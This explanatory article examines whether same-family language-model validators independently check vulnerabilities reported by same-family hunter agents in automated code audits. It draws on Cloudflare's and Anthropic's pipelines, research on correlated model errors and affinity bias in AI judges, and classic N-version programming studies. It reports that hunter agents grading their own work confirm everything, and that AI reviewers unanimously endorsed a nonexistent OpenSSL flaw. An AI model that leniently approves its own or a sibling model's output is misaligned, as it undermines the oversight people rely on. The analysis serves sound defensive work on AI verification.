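# Independent verification in AI security audits when one model family both finds and checks the bugs

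## How an automated security audit finds and checks bugs

An automated security audit searches a program's source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Agents built on large language models do most of the reading and testing. Agents called hunters search the code and report suspected vulnerabilities, and agents called validators check those reports, usually by trying to disprove them. Ordinary software called the harness assigns tasks, stores results and moves reports between stages. A suspected vulnerability is called a candidate until it passes validation, and a finding after that.

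In several published systems, the hunter and the validator run on models of the same family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model, even if they differ in size or version. The check may then be less independent than it looks, because the validator can accept a mistake that it would have made itself. To address this, teams can hide the hunter's work from the validator, use another developer's model as the validator, run the code, or ask a person to check.

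The quality of the check matters more now that candidate bugs are easier to find. *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a May 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, identifies the bottleneck as verification, patching and triage (deciding which findings are real, reachable by an attacker and urgent). By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities from its own scans of open-source software and knew of patches for 97 of them.

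### One candidate's route through Cloudflare's pipeline

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has published details of its own audit pipeline, which began as a prompt file of about 450 lines that ran a whole audit in one session. This worked at first, but after an hour or so the model's context window (the text it can hold at once) filled up and it lost track of bugs it had already found. A crash also meant starting over. Cloudflare's June 2026 post *Build your own vulnerability harness* describes the replacement, which took about six weeks to build and covers 128 code repositories.

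The replacement has two parts that are easy to confuse. The Vulnerability Discovery Harness finds candidate bugs and validates them. The Vulnerability Validation System takes the candidates that pass, along with findings from other harnesses, and prepares them for engineers. The validator, the agent that tries to disprove the hunter's findings, is therefore part of the Discovery Harness.

One of Cloudflare's examples is a parsing loop of about thirty lines that steps through memory by the wrong amount. It ends up reading from the stack, where a program keeps the data of its running functions, instead of from the message it should be parsing. Cloudflare uses the loop only to illustrate good evidence, but a candidate bug like it would go through the audit as follows.

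In the reconnaissance stage, before the search for bugs, three agents read the repository in parallel and write a description of its architecture. In an earlier account, Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), this description covers build commands, entry points, the likely attack surface and the trust boundaries, which are the places where data from an untrusted source enters code that relies on it. This stage also produces the threat model, which describes who might attack and how. The harness comes with about ten classes of attack, including injection and memory corruption, and the reconnaissance agent can add others to suit the repository. This groundwork affects the number of false positives, or reported vulnerabilities that are not real, because in Anthropic's experience their most common cause is a model that misjudges which inputs the code's owner trusts.

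Each hunter then gets one attack class and a hint about where to look. The hunter assigned to memory corruption in the message parser reads the loop and flags the step size as a possible bug. It can also compile the fragment in a sandbox and run it with memory protection switched on to see where the bad read comes from. Before filing anything, a hunter must state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. Cloudflare added this rule to prevent reports such as "a user who can write to the database can write to the database". The hunter files the candidate with a proof of concept (a test that triggers the bug when run) and a proposed patch. If it finds something suspicious outside its assignment, it starts a sibling agent to investigate and continues its own task. Siblings account for roughly 9% of tasks across the fleet.

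Validation has two passes. First, code that uses no model confirms that the cited files and paths exist and that the patch and the test parse. Then a single isolated agent tries to show that the hunter is wrong. For the parsing loop, it might look for an earlier length check that makes the bad read impossible, or for a reason why no outsider controls the message. If the agent can't disprove the candidate, the candidate becomes a finding. The agent can't file findings of its own. Cloudflare keeps the job separate because, in its experience, a hunter that grades its own work will confirm everything.

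Agents and ordinary code then merge reports that share a root cause. A second hunter, working on a different attack class, may have reported the same loop in different words. String matching was not enough to find such duplicates, and deciding whether two complicated logic flaws are the same bug took so much reasoning that Cloudflare built dedicated agents for it.

A tracer agent then checks whether an attacker's input can reach the loop from outside the system. If other repositories use the parser, the tracer starts new hunts inside them. In May Cloudflare called tracing the most important stage, because it separates a flaw in a library from a vulnerability that somebody can reach. While findings move through these stages, one agent creates hunts for areas that earlier hunters covered thinly, and another rewrites the prompts of waiting tasks based on failed validations and repeated misses.

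In the second half of the system, Cloudflare deduplicates the finding again, this time against existing records and tickets. Comparing every pair would take too many resources, so ordinary code draws up a short list of likely matches and an agent decides among them. At the next stage, judgment, an agent searches the company's wiki, tickets, configuration and deployment data to check whether the vulnerable path runs in production, whether the bug still exists in the latest version of the code and who owns it. A real bug can leave the urgent queue at this stage if nothing in production exposes it.

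The last agent adapts the proposed patch to the repository's style and runs a regression test before and after applying it. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. A person reviews the result before anyone merges it.

### The funnel

Cloudflare published lifetime counts for the pipeline as of June 2026.

| Step | Reports |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery harness | 20,799 |
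| Survived validation there | about 12,057 |
| Pool after another harness's findings joined | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as misrouted or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineers | 7,245 |

About 58% of the raw candidates survived. The other 8,742 include the validator's rejections, duplicates, candidates that someone needs to reproduce by hand, and bugs that Cloudflare deliberately routed elsewhere. The final count of 7,245 is 35% of the 20,799 raw candidates, which fits Cloudflare's statement that its loop cuts lifetime candidates by roughly 65%. However, the two counts aren't directly comparable, because the final count includes findings from the other harness that aren't in the raw count.

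These counts measure filtering, not accuracy. To measure accuracy, somebody would have to know how many of the 12,057 and how many of the discarded candidates are real bugs. Cloudflare claims no false-negative rate because nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase to compare against. Instead, it tracks whether repeat runs still find new bugs, which they do, and whether coverage is still growing. Coverage means the combinations of code area and attack class that hunters have examined.

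Cloudflare reports that the share of candidate bugs the first validation rejects fell from 40% to 11%, and credits the better context that reconnaissance now supplies. That may well be right, but the rate would also fall if the validator had become more lenient, or if a change of model had left the hunter and validator with more assumptions in common, so the drop alone doesn't show that the audit has improved.

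### Two ways for a validator to be wrong

A validator that accepts false positives lowers the pipeline's precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real. It can also reject real vulnerabilities. These false rejections lower recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the pipeline reports.

Suppose a codebase contains 100 real vulnerabilities, and the hunters report 60 of them along with 40 false positives. Without a validator, precision and recall are both 60%. If a validator keeps 54 of the real vulnerabilities and 6 of the false positives, precision rises to 90% (54 out of 60) and recall drops to 54%. A perfect validator would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. In general, if the hunters report a share *h* of the real vulnerabilities and the validator keeps a share *k* of those, recall is *h* × *k*, which cannot exceed *h*.

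The validator therefore cannot recover the 40 vulnerabilities that no hunter raised. It works from a list of candidates, and Cloudflare's cannot add to that list even if it finds a new bug. Only more or different hunting can recover the missed bugs, and their number is probably not small. A single run with Cloudflare's original prompt file found about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and the ones it found tended to be simpler. Anthropic likewise warns teams not to expect any later run to find nothing, even on unchanged code.

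This is why both companies push their discovery agents to over-report and leave the filtering to a later stage. When Anthropic asked its discovery agents to verify their own findings as well, they filtered out real vulnerabilities that a separate verification step would have confirmed.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. The judgment agent, the regression test or the engineer may still catch a false positive that gets past the validator, and an engineer who wastes an afternoon on one tends to complain. A wrongly rejected bug resurfaces only if a later hunter reports it again and the validator accepts it. Cloudflare's feedback agent may make this a little worse. It rewrites future hunting prompts partly from validation failures, so a wrong rejection could steer later hunters away from the code that contains the bug. Cloudflare reports no such case, but a team that looks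 only at its accepted findings would have trouble spotting one.

### Which model does what at Cloudflare

In its June post, Cloudflare describes using one model for the whole discovery harness, including its validator, and a completely different model for the later validation system. It says it wants the two models to double-check each other. Cloudflare doesn't name either model, but it mentions different training data and interchangeable providers, which suggests that the models come from different developers.

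As described, the agent that tries to disprove a candidate bug runs on the same model as the hunter that raised it. The second model receives only the candidates that survive this check. It can remove a false positive that the first model accepted as both hunter and validator, but it cannot restore a real bug that the first model rejected. Its task is also partly different, because as the judgment agent it spends much of its effort on whether production exposes the bug.

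Cloudflare's May post does not quite match its June post. In the May text, Cloudflare described the agent between the hunter and the queue as having a different prompt, a different model and no ability to file findings, but the post's table of stages lists only the different prompt and the bar on filing for the validator. Cloudflare may have changed the arrangement between May and June, or the May sentence may refer to the later triage stages. It has not explained the difference. The safest reading of the two posts is that a second model checks findings somewhere in the pipeline, but that in June the validator did not use it when first trying to disprove a finding.

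Cloudflare's service for customers is simpler. It opened to invited customers on 3 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI’s cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026). Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues write in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the service uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber for reconnaissance, hunting and validation. Ordinary code then checks the results, and Cloudflare's staff validate the output before a customer sees it. The post mentions no model from another developer, so the software and the staff provide the independent part of the check.

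### Why teams stay with one family

None of these companies explains why it uses the same model family for the hunter and the validator, so one has to infer the reasons from how developers sell and package their models.

Access is probably the strongest reason for using one model family to both find and check bugs. Cloudflare used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model behind its May post, by invitation. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber through a tier for approved defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). When OpenAI launched Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, in May, Quartz (2026) reported that access was limited and that interested organisations had to request a scan or contact the sales team. A team admitted to one such programme has one very strong model. To add a second family, it must apply to another programme or use a weaker model from the open market. Generally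 available models also carry extra safeguards, which Cloudflare notes were absent from its copy of Mythos Preview.

Buying from a single AI developer is also simpler. The security company Chainguard sells its bug-hunting product through Anthropic's Claude Marketplace, and Help Net Security's *Chainguard Harness uses frontier AI to test running applications for vulnerabilities* (2026) lists consolidated AI spending among the benefits for customers. This is a vendor's pitch, but it reflects what the vendor thinks buyers want. A second developer means a second contract, and usually a second company that receives the source code. For Cloudflare's customer service, prompts go to OpenAI's servers after a redaction step, and another provider would need the same arrangements.

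The available tools also make it easier to use one model family for both finding and checking bugs. Anthropic's guide uses Claude Opus throughout, from threat modeling and sandboxing to discovery, verification, triage and patching. It comes with an open-source framework, the *defending-code-reference-harness*, which a team can clone and start from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework's containers allow network traffic only to the model's API, so adding another provider requires opening the sandbox to more traffic and managing another set of credentials. Prompts also need adjusting for a different model. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview itself to tailor its harness to that model's strengths, and that kind of work may not carry over to a rival model.

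If one verification pass lets too many bad findings through, Anthropic suggests using several independent verifiers, possibly on different models, and taking a majority vote. A different model can still belong to the same family. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a pipeline with the same eight stages as Cloudflare's May version, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 hunts for bugs and Claude Opus 4.7 validates the findings. Its documentation correctly labels the validator "different model from Hunt", but this is still same-family validation because both models belong to Anthropic's Claude family. Cross-family validation would use a validator from another family, normally one made by another developer.

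## Why models of one family repeat each other's mistakes

A validator checks the candidates that the hunter reported, not a random sample of code, and every false candidate is a mistake that the hunter's model has already made. How many false positives get through depends on the validator's error rate on those cases, which its average error rate may not reflect.

A validator's score on randomly chosen safe functions is a poor guide to how many of the hunter's false candidates it will reject. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly sees a vulnerability in 2% of the safe functions it reads. A hunter built on it reads 10,000 safe functions and files 200 false candidates. The validator also errs on 2% of safe functions, so it would score 98% on a test of randomly chosen ones. It accepts 4 of the 200 candidates (2%) if its mistakes are independent of the hunter's, but all 200 if it makes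 exactly the same mistakes.

Cloudflare's hunters are at the bad end of that range, since they confirmed everything when they graded their own work. But they could also see their own arguments, which may have made them more likely to agree whichever model did the checking.

If a model picked up a false assumption from its family's shared training data or base model, such as that a certain library function never checks the length of its input, the other models in the family probably have it too. This is an inference from how developers build models. Models from different families can also make the same mistake, because some code misleads almost any reader. If the length check that makes a memory read safe is three files away behind a macro, a validator from any developer may miss it.

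### How much a second validator adds

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that two checkers accept a case, and let *r* be the correlation between their decisions. At *r* = 0 one decision gives no information about the other, and at *r* = 1 the two always coincide. The probability that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the two decisions were independent, both checkers would accept with probability *p*₁*p*₂. The remaining term is the covariance, which is how much more often they accept together than they would if independent. A yes-or-no decision with probability *p* has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so multiplying *r* by them gives the covariance. *r* can also be negative, which means the checkers tend to accept different cases.

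In another invented example, 300 of 1,000 candidates are real. The first validator accepts 90% of the real candidates and 20% of the false ones, which leaves 270 real vulnerabilities and 140 false positives. The team then adds a second validator with the same rates and keeps only the candidates that both accept.

| Check | Real vulnerabilities kept | False positives kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
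| First validator alone | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| Both, *r* = 0 | 243 | 28 | 90% |
| Both, *r* = 0.2 | 248 | 50 | 83% |
| Both, *r* = 0.6 | 259 | 95 | 73% |

Correlation between validators leaves more false positives in the queue but causes fewer false rejections. An independent second validator removes 112 of the 140 remaining false positives and rejects 27 real vulnerabilities. One correlated with the first at *r* = 0.6 removes 45 and rejects 11, so a team that judged its pipeline by recall alone would prefer the correlated pair. When the two validators have equal acceptance rates, the second rejects 1 − *r* times as many false positives and real vulnerabilities as an independent one would.

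For simplicity, the example uses the same *r* for real and false candidates. A team should estimate *r* separately for each group. Two competent validators accept most real candidates and reject most false ones, so pooling the groups would make them look highly correlated merely because both are often right. The 20% acceptance rate also has to be measured on false candidates that the team's own hunter produced, as the 10,000 functions illustrate.

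### How many votes a panel is worth

Anthropic's suggestion of several verifiers and a majority vote runs into the same correlation. A standard way to express the loss is the effective number of votes, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. If *k* votes each have variance σ² and are independent, their average has variance σ²/*k*. If every pair correlates at *r*, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is

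*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten validators at *r* = 0.53 count as 10/5.77, or about 1.7, independent votes. A hundred count as just under 1.9, and adding more cannot raise the total above 1/*r*, which is also about 1.9.

The value 0.53 appears in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a paper about training rather than audits. Xin used rule-based software to mark 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model had written to mathematics problems. The software's marking errors correlated at 0.53 within a group, so eight answers carried as much information as 1.7 independent ones. This correlation is between one checker's errors on several answers, whereas an audit panel has several checkers judging one candidate. Xin also notes that some of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

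A setting closer to a panel of validators happened to produce the same value. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 judges at Amazon, made from seven models with three prompts each, to decide whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a colour. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges that ran the same model under different prompts, and 0.34 between judges from different families. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Single judges averaged 88.0% accuracy. A panel of three prompts on one model reached 89.9%, and a panel of three families with one prompt each reached 91.8%, which is twice the gain over a single judge. The reference labels came partly from the panel, because the team accepted a label without human review when the panel's majority agreed with it. A sample audit suggests that this affected only a few percent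 of those labels.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a much smaller family effect. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be defensible, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

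Kohli's sample contains only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. They correlated at about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. On a second task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the gap between same-family pairs and pairs from different developers was about twice as large.

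These results conflict less than they seem to, because "same family" means different things in them. Scarinci and colleagues compared one model with itself under another prompt, while Kohli compared sibling models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Changing the prompt may leave most of a model's mistakes in place, while switching to a sibling model may remove a good part of them. That would be mildly encouraging for a pipeline with Claude Sonnet as hunter and Claude Opus as validator, but two pairs of siblings are little evidence, and Kohli warns that code review may behave differently. Kohli also found that asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

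*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula for the effective number of votes describes only what happens when one averages standardised errors. The formula doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, or the precision of a pipeline in which every validator must agree. When two validators must both accept a finding, the formula for joint acceptance applies instead.

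### Shared wrong answers

Asking the same model again is the extreme case of same-family validation. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, took nine reading-comprehension questions with three possible answers each, removed the passages they were about, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the answers in random order. Without the passage the model could only guess, yet on three of the nine questions it gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so a majority vote would have chosen that answer. The test is artificial, but it shows why consistency across repeated runs is weak evidence that a candidate bug is real.

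The largest measurements across models come from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was about 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

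Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most often when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by another 7.6. On Helm, which covers many proprietary models whose architecture is not public, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By the regression's coefficients, two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models, regardless of developer. The same calculation on the Hugging Face data gives 5 points, less than the effect of a shared developer or a shared architecture.

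A common origin therefore raises the overlap in models' mistakes. But a team that picks the two best models on the market, from different developers, may also end up with a pair whose mistakes coincide unusually often. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide to this overlap either. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

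The 60% figure does not belong in the formula for joint acceptance, because it measures how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option, whereas *r* measures how often two checkers are wrong on the same cases. Validators that answer only yes or no always agree when both are wrong. The study also used models that are now old, including Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and tested them on general knowledge and reasoning, not source code. It provides good evidence that shared errors are common and are associated with developer, architecture and accuracy, but it does not estimate how common they are in a current audit.

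Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each developer as the answer key for all the other models. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they got wrong themselves. Similarly, in an audit, a validator that shares the hunter's misconception accepts a false positive, and a cheap validator that checks a stronger hunter may reject a real vulnerability because it cannot follow the attack.

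Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, gave judge models a task more like a validator's. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 exam-style questions in free text, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without a reference solution. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which the researchers used to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the similarity measure corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

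All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate in multiple choice, at 51% against 41%. Among the Qwen and Llama judges, the effect was weaker in the larger models but didn't disappear.

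Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A judge without a reference solution has nothing external to check an answer against, so it will tend to accept any answer it would have given itself. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise that a related model wrote the answer, so hiding which model wrote a report would not remove this part of the problem.

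Some of the shared mistakes counted in such studies may reflect flawed questions or answer keys. On seven questions in Bradley's second data set, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, but six of those questions had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option. He considers such cases exceptional. Still, a human label on a candidate is worth checking when several different validators all contradict it.

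### Why hard cases defeat separate checkers

Software engineers ran into correlated errors long before language models, when they tried N-version programming. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and the majority output is used. The hope is that the teams make different mistakes. The technique was expensive and was used mostly in safety-critical systems, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

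In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (journal version 1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that shared tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

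Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst handled more than 99% of the inputs correctly. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the number expected if failures were independent (about 126, worked back from the test statistic that the paper reports). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but fails in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson attribute both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than to the specification. The common faults occurred at both universities, and the program by the most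 experienced real-time programmer contained several. About half of all the faults involved more than one program.

The experiment covered one small program, written by students. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed the work. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it fails.

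Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had meanwhile worked out why people who never communicate can still fail together. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

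average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give the square of the average, so the excess over that is exactly the variance in difficulty. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that practically never occur.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, that half of all programmers fail on each of those, and that nobody fails on the rest. Each programmer then fails on 5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programmers would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. Even if the programmers never communicate, they both fail on 2.5%, ten times as many. By the earlier formula, their failures have a correlation of 0.47.

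The argument applies to an audit if θ(*x*) is the share of comparable validators that would accept the false candidate *x*. It also explains why a majority vote makes a mistake less likely when only a minority of validators would make it, but more likely when most of them would. For example, if 60% of validators would accept a particular false candidate, one validator accepts it with probability 60%, a majority of three with 65% and a majority of nine with 73%.

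Varying difficulty may also partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more overlap among the errors of more accurate models. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch the faults peculiar to one program, leaving the ones many programmers share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this effect in a model where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If developers similarly train away their models' individual quirks, the remaining errors would cluster on the cases that are hard for every model, even if no developer copied another.

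Eckhardt and Lee draw all programmers from one population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions that teams develop by different methods, and showed that such diversity lowers the probability of joint failure. With two methods A and B, each input has two difficulties, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

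average of θ_A θ_B = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

In the example, suppose programmers who use method B also find 10% of inputs hard. If these are the same inputs as for method A, joint failures stay at 2.5%. If half of them are the same, joint failures fall to 1.25%. If only a tenth are the same, joint failures fall to 0.25%, as under independence, and with no overlap the two methods never fail together. Programs written with different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would under independence, which is impossible for two programs drawn from one population.

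Using a validator from the same family as the hunter is like sampling again from the same population of models. A validator from another family helps to the extent that the cases it has difficulty with differ from the hunter's. That difference was small on Kohli's sentence pairs and larger on Amazon's product descriptions, where the comparison was with the same model given a new prompt.

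## Separating the validator from the hunter within one family

A team with access to only one model family can still change the validator's inputs, task and model size. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the hunter and the validator then come from one population but use different methods. This helps if a model that accepted a false candidate during a long search rejects it when starting from the source code and trying to refute the claim.

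### What the validator sees

The usual first step is to run the validator in a fresh context, a new session with none of the hunter's conversation. By the time a hunter files a candidate, its session may contain hours of searching, abandoned ideas and arguments for the bug. An early misreading can shape everything after it, and a fresh session should remove such errors. It also leaves the validator room in its context window to reread the code. Cloudflare keeps each agent below 25% of its context window because, in its experience, a model with a full window starts to hallucinate. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites an experiment by Song in which review in a fresh context beat review in the same session.

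Giving the validator a fresh context doesn't shield it from the hunter's argument if the candidate report repeats that argument. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, warn that the report may bias a model that judges it, and that invented claims are hard to tell from true ones without checking the repository. They offer this as a reason for their design, not as a measured effect.

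A harness can therefore withhold the hunter's reasoning and pass on only the claim. In Cloudflare's example of the parsing loop, the validator would receive the claim that the loop reads from the wrong memory, and would have to work out the step size and the attacker's route itself. An invented call path in the hunter's reasoning then can't reach the validator, although the same model may generate it again. The validator may also reject a real but complicated attack because it can't reconstruct it.

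If several validators receive different information, then discuss the case and vote, they can also overlook facts that only one of them knows. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups on the other Claude models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A panel of validators could similarly outvote the one member that had seen the decisive length check. Letting any validator reject a candidate by citing code avoids this, but it also lets any one of them throw out a real bug.

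### What the validator has to do

Telling the validator to disprove a candidate bug should counter a model's tendency to agree, because the validator then has to look for evidence against the claim. Agarwal cites measurements by Jain and colleagues in which model judges accepted 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. According to PentesterLab (2026), the security company Mandiant also has its harness generate a broad range of hypotheses and then validate or disprove them before a person reproduces the exploit.

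Cloudflare found that setting two agents against each other was much more effective than telling one agent to be careful. But it gave no figures, and the second agent may have run on a different model, so the improvement may be only partly due to the adversarial instruction.

Cloudflare's validator also can't file findings. If it could, it might refute a claim and then replace it with a similar bug it noticed nearby, which no other agent would have checked. Cloudflare doesn't give this as its reason, but the rule does prevent a validator from checking its own findings.

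An audit can also split the question. Cloudflare asks separately whether the code has a bug and whether an attacker can reach it from outside, because it found that the model answers each narrow question better than the combined one. A validator given the combined question may reject a real flaw in a library because one application doesn't expose it, or accept a harmless feature as a bug because the code plainly does something dangerous.

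InfraScope, which Dong and colleagues built to search AI software for variants of known vulnerabilities, used DeepSeek-V3.2 for both its hunter and its validator. Of the 31 candidates it reported in a benchmark, 7 were false positives. In most of these, a test had shown that a dangerous operation could run, but the validator had misjudged who was allowed to trigger it. One false positive involved a notebook in the simulator IsaacSim that is meant to run code supplied by its authorised user. Dong and colleagues had already given the validator a separate verdict for risky library code that the application doesn't expose. Checking separately whether an operation can run and who may trigger it makes such errors easier to locate, but the validator still has to know what the software's owner permits.

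### The Refute-or-Promote field study

Agarwal combined most of these separations in one pipeline and ran it for 31 days on seven targets, including security libraries, the C++ standard and major compilers. Most of the agents were Anthropic's Claude models. Three or more hunters searched different parts of a target in parallel, and each had to explain why a candidate bug might not be exploitable before reporting it. Each reported candidate then went through four stages.

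| Stage | Agents | What the validators see | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One advocate, two validators | The claim only | About 63% of candidates |
| B | Two advocates, three validators, one of them on a larger model | Full analysis, claim only, or a selective summary | About 42% of those left |
| C | Agents that run tests and recheck severity | The surviving candidate | The remainder, with Stage D |
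| D | A critic from another model family | A short summary and entry points | The remainder, with Stage C |

In Stages A and B, advocates argue that the candidate is exploitable and validators try to refute that claim, all in fresh contexts. A candidate passes Stage A only if neither validator finds a refutation in the code and the advocate makes a plausible case for an attack. Telling validators to disprove a candidate encourages false rejections, which the advocates are meant to limit. In Stage C, agents also challenge the claimed severity, and they lowered the score in 8 of 9 measured cases.

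The pipeline rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%. Two campaigns, on the colour-management library lcms2 and the cryptographic library wolfSSL, used the settled protocol but had not helped to shape it. In those campaigns the pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%, so the result is compatible with the overall rate but too imprecise to confirm it.

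Stage B killed a smaller share of candidates than Stage A, even though it had more validators, one of them on a larger model. Perhaps Stage A had already removed the easy false positives, or more of the remaining candidates were real. The survivors may also have been the cases that mislead the whole model family. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they are also rough. The reported percentages imply that Stages A and B made about 134 of the 135 kills, yet Agarwal credits the cross-family stage alone with several. Agarwal explains that the merged totals don't shrink neatly from stage to stage because some campaigns added new candidates in waves.

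As with Cloudflare's funnel, the kill rate measures how many candidates the validators rejected, not whether they were right to. Agarwal lists twelve security results that outsiders had accepted: four entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and eight merged fixes without one. These are about a third of the roughly 36 surviving candidates, but others were still under review, so the pipeline's precision is unknown. (The paper's headline total of 36 outcomes is a different count that includes defects in the C++ standard and in compilers.) Agarwal did not measure recall, and the validators unanimously rejected at least one real vulnerability that a person later rescued.

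Agarwal, the study's only author, ran the campaigns, wrote the rules and judged the results. The protocol changed during the campaigns, and 56 of its rules came from failures in the OpenSSL work. Agarwal assigned the earlier kills to stages retrospectively, and no second person checked the assignments. The results also depended heavily on the target. About 15 agents on the file-system library libfuse produced two CVE entries, while more than 80 on Chrome produced none.

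Agarwal's kill rates show that same-family validators can reject a large share of what same-family hunters report. The Stage A validators had a fresh context, an instruction to refute, and no access to the advocate's reasoning all at once, and Agarwal ran no test with a stage removed, so the kill rates can't show which of these conditions mattered.

### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

The pipeline's main failure came in the first OpenSSL campaign, before running a test became mandatory. Agents reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker learn about protected data from how software responds to altered messages, in the part of OpenSSL that handles encrypted messages. Ten dedicated reviewers, including an arbiter on a larger model, unanimously confirmed it and rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10. Agarwal writes elsewhere that more than 80 agents endorsed the finding, but that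 is the size of the whole campaign, and the detailed account attributes the unanimous confirmation to the ten reviewers.

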